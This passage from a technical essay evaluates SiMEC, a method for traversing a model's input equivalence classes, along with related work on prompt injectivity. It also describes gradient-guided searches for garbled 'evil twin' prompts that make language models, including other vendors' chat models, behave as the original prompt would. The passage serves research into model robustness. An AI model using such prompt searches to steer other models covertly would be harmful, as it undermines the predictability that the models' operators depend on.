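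Benfenati and colleagues also report a small test in the preprint, using decoded outputs from 14 images of the digit 4 and two sets of eight sentences. They divided the outputs by whether they changed the prediction, then plotted the original class's probability for each group. This probability was generally lower for SiMExp than for SiMEC, as intended, except among the masked-word sentences that kept their prediction.

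Dividing the outputs this way makes the plots a weak test of SiMEC. Every decoded output that changes the prediction is a failure for SiMEC, no matter how much probability the model still gives the original class. The share of outputs in each group would be a better measure than the curves within the groups.

### How flat would a random walk be?

Neither baseline takes random steps of the same length as SiMEC's and stops at the same distance. This missing comparison matters most, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is already almost null.

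A random vector of length 1 in n dimensions has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each of n perpendicular directions. If r of those directions are sensitive, the part of the vector that lies in them has a root-mean-square length of √(r/n). For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and nine sensitive directions, this is √(9/3072), or about 0.054. On average, the other 99.7% of a random step's squared length lies in null directions.

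We can use the same ratio to compare a random step with a SiMExp step of the same length δ. SiMExp picks one of the r sensitive eigenvectors at random, so its average squared effect on the output is δ² times the sum of their eigenvalues divided by r. For a random direction, we divide the same sum by n. To first order, the root-mean-square effect of a random step is therefore √(r/n) times that of a SiMExp step, whatever the eigenvalues are.

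| Dataset | Values that can change | Sensitive directions, at most | √(r/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 0.054 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, one token | 768 | 2 | 0.051 |
| WinoBias, one token | 768 | 768 | 1 |

The image rows count pixel values, but SiMEC moves embeddings. An embedding layer that maps different images to different embeddings must output at least as many numbers as there are pixel values, so the ratios for embeddings are the same or smaller. The text rows assume base-size BERT models.

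WinoBias is the exception because the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With about 30,000 outputs and only 768 numbers to change, the dimensions alone don't guarantee any null directions. SiMEC may then be following directions whose eigenvalues are nonzero but small enough to count as zero. A random baseline would be especially informative here because random steps aren't guaranteed to be nearly null.

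The ratio gives a rough estimate of what a random walk would do on CIFAR-10. If SiMExp lowered the original class's probability from 0.878 to 0.705, random steps of the same length would change it by about 0.173 × 0.054, or 0.009. On the published plot, where the vertical axis runs from 0.4 to 1, the random walk's curve would look almost as flat as SiMEC's. The estimate ignores curvature, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it shows that a flat curve alone is weak evidence that a traversal worked.

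### When null directions do no better than random ones

Curvature can remove SiMEC's advantage altogether. Suppose the output is the sum of the squares of 3,072 inputs, so that the equivalence classes are spheres, and a walk starts where the output is 1. It takes 1,000 steps of length 0.01 in one of three ways:

- Random null directions: each step adds exactly 0.0001 to the output, which ends at 1.1.
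- Completely random directions: the output also ends at about 1.1, give or take 0.01.
- The one sensitive direction, inwards or outwards at random: the radius typically changes by about 0.3, so the output ends near 0.5 or 1.7.

The second walk shows that the null directions make almost no difference, because both kinds of random step drift outwards at the same rate. Comparing only the first and third walks would wrongly suggest that they work very well.

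Shorter steps don't reduce the drift if the walk still has to go the same distance. When a walk picks each null direction on these spheres at random, its drift and its average squared distance from the start both equal the number of steps times the squared step length. A walk with a Newton correction after each step would keep the output very close to 1, which neither of the other walks can do.

SiMExp's results are still useful as a positive control. They show that the software can tell sensitive eigenvectors from null ones, and that steps chosen by the same rule are long enough to change the output. Without them, we might suspect that SiMEC's steps were too short to affect anything. But SiMExp is the opposite extreme from SiMEC, and most directions in the space behave much more like SiMEC's, so the fact that SiMEC changes the output less than SiMExp doesn't show that computing null directions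 was worth the effort.

A traversal is best judged at distances where random steps would noticeably change the output. Suppose the sensitive directions have a root-mean-square singular value of 1. By the same first-order estimate, a random displacement of 0.3 changes the output by about 0.016, and a displacement of 5 (about 23 brightness levels per pixel value) changes it by about 0.27. At 0.3, a random step already changes the output so little that a traversal can't do much better. If a traversal can keep the output within 0.01 of its starting value at a distance of 5, it has found an input that random noise wouldn't.

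Benfenati and colleagues published the work in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, so it has passed peer review, but conference reviewers don't usually repeat experiments. The code is public, and a random walk needs no Jacobian, so adding one as a baseline would take little work or compute.

### A protocol for testing a traversal

The following procedure works for SiMEC and, with small changes, for other traversals.

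1. **Set the limits first.** Choose the output of interest, the largest change that still counts as constant, and the distance that counts as a real change to the input. For a classifier, these might be a total variation distance of 0.01 and half the median distance between two images of the same class.
2. **Run several walks from each input.** Twenty inputs with five seeds each would be a reasonable minimum. They should include inputs on which the model isn't very confident, since near-certain probabilities hardly respond to anything. The hate-speech model took about 0.31 seconds per token and iteration on an H100 GPU, so 100 walks of 1,000 iterations that each change one token would take between eight and nine hours.
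3. **Test real inputs.** At regular intervals, decode the current point, limit it to the permitted range and round it to what a file can store. Run the model on the result and compare the full distribution with that of the original input. Keep the result for the raw embedding too, because a gap between the two shows how much of the change comes from decoding.
4. **Plot output change against distance.** Use the distance between the decoded input and the original, and show each walk separately.
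5. **Repeat with random directions.** Start from the same inputs, use the same decoder and limits, and continue until the random walks reach the same distances. The traversal has succeeded at the distances where it stays within the tolerance and the random walks don't. If the method corrects its drift, run it once without the correction to see how much the correction contributes.
6. **Compare the seeds.** Measure the distances between endpoints as well as their distances from the start. When calculating uncertainty, average the walks from one input before averaging over inputs, since walks with a shared start aren't independent examples of the model's behaviour.
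7. **Ask people.** Show them the original and the decoded endpoint, and ask whether they see a difference. Then ask other people to name the category of the endpoint alone, as in the metamer experiments. Include some identical pairs, to measure how often people report a difference that isn't there, and some pairs that differ by random noise of the same size.

People's answers determine what kind of result we have. If they see no difference, we have confirmed only that the model ignores a change people can't see either. If they see a difference but name the same category, the model is ignoring something visible that may well be irrelevant to its task. If they name a different category while the model's output stays the same, we have found an invariance-based adversarial example.

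## Does the method carry over to large language models?

Published SiMEC runs on text have not gone beyond BERT, and in the main experiments only one token per sentence could change. On an H100 GPU, 1,000 iterations took five minutes, or about 0.3 seconds each. In the 2024 preprint, which used an older A100, 1,000 iterations averaged 7,089 seconds per sentence, almost two hours. Benfenati and colleagues name larger architectures, with embeddings of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers per token, as future work.

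As of October 2026, searches for SiMEC by name and title found no application to a larger generative model, though someone may have published one under another name. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) presents some related theory. It describes a "functional equivalence set" for language models with frozen weights and uses null spaces to study when adversarial changes are undetectable.

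### What a larger model costs

The computation SiMEC needs grows with the cube of the number of values that can change. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized generative model, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 in BERT, so diagonalising the metric for one token takes about 150 times as much computation. If 20 tokens can change, the metric has 81,920 rows and takes up 27 gigabytes of memory in single precision. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would take up 67 terabytes.

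Most of this work is avoidable, because Llama computes the scores of all 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary from the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden state. If those numbers stay fixed, so does every probability, so we need the Jacobian of only 4,096 outputs. Computing it takes 4,096 backward passes, and storing it for 20 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes. That is slow for a walk of 1,000 steps but feasible on one large GPU. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the Jacobian would take 67 gigabytes, and we would need a method that never stores it.

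### How many null directions does word prediction leave?

The same bottleneck limits the number of sensitive directions. BERT computes its prediction for a masked word from 768 numbers at that position, so keeping the prediction fixed imposes at most 768 conditions, however large the vocabulary. But a single token has only 768 numbers to change, which may leave nothing to walk along. (BERT's normalisation steps, which subtract the average of a vector's entries, can leave a null direction or two, but not hundreds.)

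More changeable tokens help, and more predictions to preserve hurt:

| Tokens that can change | Output held fixed | Null directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (768 numbers) | all probabilities at one position | none from this count |
| 1 (768 numbers) | difference between two words' logits | 767 |
| 20 (15,360 numbers) | all probabilities at one position | 14,592 |
| 20 (15,360 numbers) | all probabilities at 10 positions | 7,680 |
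| 20 (15,360 numbers) | all probabilities at 20 positions | none from this count |

The last two rows matter for generative models, which generate an answer one token at a time. A change to the prompt that preserves the first token's probabilities can still alter the second token's. If we want to preserve the probabilities at every position of a 20-token answer, a 20-token prompt may have no null directions left.

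The WinoBias runs changed one token, so it matters which output they held fixed. The slides by Benfenati and colleagues call the task "masked prediction", but neither the slides nor the paper's main text specifies the output or the threshold below which an eigenvalue counted as zero.

An iteration took 0.300 seconds per token on WinoBias, about the same as the 0.310 on the hate-speech classifier, which has only three outputs. A straightforward Jacobian for BERT's 30,000 possible words would need about 10,000 times as many backward passes as one for three outputs. The WinoBias runs therefore probably used a shortcut or, as the low swap counts also suggested, a short list of candidate words. With ten candidates, at least 758 null directions would remain, and SiMEC's flat curves on WinoBias would be unsurprising.

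### Sentences are isolated points

A null direction in embedding space doesn't guarantee that there is another sentence the model treats the same. Suppose a language has ten words, with the numbers 0 to 9 as their embeddings, and a model reads two-word sentences and outputs x₁ + √2x₂. The equivalence class of the sentence (7, 0) is a straight line along the direction (−√2, 1). No other sentence lies on that line, because √2 is irrational and so no other pair of whole numbers gives exactly 7.

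The output is 7 everywhere on the line. A walk along it passes through (5.59, 1), where the nearest sentence is (6, 1), with an output of 7.41. Later it passes through (−0.07, 5), where the nearest sentence is (0, 5), with an output of 7.07. So we can use the walk to find candidate sentences, but we have to run the model on each one to find out whether its output is close enough to 7.

If we define equivalence classes by paths and allow only sentences as inputs, every sentence in a real model is also alone in its equivalence class, because no continuous path connects one token to another. We could drop the path requirement and look for any other sentence with exactly the same output. In the example there isn't one, and there is now a proof that something similar holds for most language models.

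### Can two prompts give the same hidden state?

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most generative language models. In these models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. They prove that, with probability one, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called *injective*.

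The proof treats the hidden states as functions of the model's weights. Suppose a model had a single weight θ, and two prompts had the hidden states θ and θ². These would be equal only if θ were 0 or 1, and the probability of drawing exactly 0 or 1 from a Gaussian distribution is zero.

The same argument works for a full transformer if its components are *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. The squared distance between two prompts' hidden states is then a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. For example, if the prompts first differ at some early token, the weights make one attention head copy that token's information to the last position.

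They show that the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the probability that training pushes the weights into the exceptional set stays zero.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, random initial weights from a distribution with a density, step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activations such as GELU. It fails if two tokens have identical embeddings, and it doesn't cover ReLU or weights rounded to a few bits. It covers only ordinary and mini-batch gradient descent. Developers usually train large language models with variants of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to those models.

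Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared all 5 billion pairs of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, counting a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision, and found none. The smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.98 for a version of Llama-3.1-70B with weights rounded to four bits.

In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, compared the results, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits the vocabulary of Gemma3-1B, one of the models they tested. GPT-2 Small has a smaller vocabulary, so the same count would give about 13 billion pairs.

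They also report that rounding the weights more than doubled the smallest distances. Their table supports this for eight-bit weights, but with four-bit weights the smallest distance rose by only 54% for Mistral-7B and 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding caused no collisions.

The theorem is compatible with the thousands of null directions in the table above because it concerns prompts made of real tokens, while the null directions lead through embeddings that belong to no token. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise states that transformers aren't invertible in general, because some of their steps merge different inputs, but are invertible if the inputs are restricted to language.

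If a traversal uses the exact hidden state as the output, the theorem means that no two prompts are equivalent. The same is normally true of the exact probabilities, because a model with many more tokens in its vocabulary than hidden units usually turns different hidden states into different probabilities.

### Different hidden states, nearly the same answer

Injectivity rules out exact matches but not close ones. In the ten-word language, (7, 0) and (0, 5) have outputs of 7 and 7.07. If we extend the vocabulary to the numbers 0 to 99, the outputs of (99, 0) and (0, 70) differ by only 0.005. The function is still injective, but more sentences fall within the same range of outputs.

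We can show by counting that large models must have close matches too. GPT-2 Small's last hidden state has 768 numbers, and normalisation keeps each within a fixed range. If we divide each range into 10,000 equal slices, there are 10³⁰⁷² possible combinations of slices. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and there are more possible 654-token prompts than combinations. So at least two different 654-token prompts must have last hidden states that differ by at most a ten-thousandth of the range in every number. A search through 5 billion random pairs has practically no chance of finding such a pair.

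Hidden states can also be far apart and still give similar probabilities. They may differ mostly in directions that the final layer barely uses, or one token may be so likely that a large change in the logits hardly affects the probabilities. And if the model always outputs its most likely token, only which token ranks first affects the output.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) shows that different prompts can converge inside real models. It compares ordinary prompts with machine-generated ones that have a similar effect, by converting the last token's hidden state at each layer into word probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, the probabilities for the two kinds of prompt start out similar, diverge in the middle layers and converge sharply in the last few. In base models, they tend to differ from the early layers on but also converge at the end.

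The practical question is therefore how much difference in the output we will accept, and which differences we care about.

### Holding one answer fixed

The option that takes the least compute is to fix a single number, such as the probability of one answer. This needs one backward pass per step and leaves all but one direction null. On WinoBias, for example, we could fix the difference between the logits of "he" and "she" and look for changes to the input that don't affect which pronoun the model prefers, or by how much.

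If only the difference between two logits is fixed, the rest of the distribution can change freely. A model that gives "he" 60% and "she" 30% could end up giving them 6% and 3%, with another word at 91%, without changing the difference between the logits for "he" and "she". Fixing the probability of "he" at 60% prevents this but lets "she" vary between 0 and 40%.

For a longer answer, we can fix the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is also a single number. But the first token could become less likely and the second more likely without changing the sum. The probability of a differently worded answer with the same meaning could also change, even though the probability of the original answer stays the same.

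### Working without the full matrix

If we want to preserve the whole distribution for a long prompt, we can multiply by the Jacobian without storing it. The *Jacobian-vector product* Jv is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v. Software for training networks can compute it with about as much computation as two forward passes, and a backward pass gives Jᵀu for any output vector u. Setting u = Jv gives JᵀJv, the pullback metric times v. With 20 changeable Llama tokens, we need only a few vectors of 81,920 numbers instead of the 27-gigabyte metric.

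Repeated products of this kind converge on the most sensitive directions. We can compute the strongest few hundred and remove a random vector's components along them. This is one form of the partial decomposition that Benfenati and colleagues plan to try.

However, the directions we haven't computed may still matter. In the earlier example, the Jacobian has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and a step of (1, 0, 0) changes the output by a distance of 1. If we remove only the step's component along the strongest direction, (1, 2, 1), the remaining step still changes the output by 0.71. To eliminate that change, we would need the second sensitive direction too.

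With an iterative least-squares solver, we don't have to choose a number of directions. The solver looks for the smallest correction that makes J times the corrected step zero, using one Jacobian-vector product and one backward pass per round. But it converges slowly when some directions are far more sensitive than others, as happens with confident predictions. Whichever method we use, we can check how sensitive the resulting step is with one more Jacobian-vector product.

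Computing null directions may be more worthwhile for language models than for image classifiers, because more of a random step can lie in directions that affect the output. For a CIFAR-10 image, the sensitive part of a random step is only about 5% of the step's length. If k tokens can change and we hold one prediction fixed, up to 1/k of the directions are sensitive, so the sensitive part can rise to about 1/√k of the step's length, or 22% for 20 tokens.

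### Searching over prompts directly

The third option gives up the path and searches among real prompts for one with nearly the same effect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measure the difference between two prompts by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the texts they produce. This is the average, over texts generated from the original prompt, of

log P(text | original) − log P(text | replacement).

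It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The search generates 100 texts from the original prompt and looks for a replacement prompt that makes those texts most likely. It starts from a prompt suggested by GPT-4. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising token replacements, then swaps tokens to reduce the divergence between the outputs of the two prompts. In a test on 100 instructions with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the final prompt was closer to the original by this measure than GPT-4's suggestion in 92% of cases.

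The replacements usually look like nonsense. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested a fluent question about aerating soil in a garden, with a divergence of 19.4. The search found a garbled string with a divergence of 3.7. The string still contains "aerate soil" and the Hungarian word for "two", so some of the meaning remains.

A divergence of 3.7 is far from equivalence by the standards of the earlier sections. A typical text from the original prompt is about 40 times less likely under the replacement. In a text of 100 tokens, a factor of only 1.04 per token is enough to produce this difference. Melamed and colleagues chose this measure partly because it limits the total variation distance, which is at most the square root of half the divergence. For a divergence of 3.7 this limit is 1.36, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

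The direction of the comparison also matters. If a replacement produced the original's texts half the time and unrelated texts the other half, the divergence would be only 0.69. So we should also generate texts from the replacement and check how likely the original is to produce them.

Unlike many of the image metamers, these prompts often work on other models. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 3 for how faithfully they responded to the original instruction. Gemini Pro got the top score on 75 of the 100 prompts, Claude 3 Haiku on 36, and Vicuna-7B itself on 71. This rating is a much looser test than comparing distributions, and a model could pass it by guessing the request from a few words left from the original.

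Close matches may be common when prompts are long. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) tested every prompt up to a given length, which was feasible because its models simply predict sequences of zeros and ones. Many prompts had divergences close to zero, and their number grew as the length limit increased.

Like a metamer, the replacement doesn't show which of its differences from the original matter. We could get closer to a traversal by changing one token at a time and accepting only prompts whose divergence from the original stays below a limit. But this walk can get stuck when two changes cancel out only if we make them together. In the ten-word language, going from (7, 0) to (0, 5) one word at a time requires passing through either (0, 0), where the output is 0, or (7, 5), where it is 14.07.

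Changing two tokens at once would allow that step but would make the search much larger. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 ways to replace one token and 190 billion ways to replace two, so the method would have to use gradients to shorten the list before running the model on any of the candidates.
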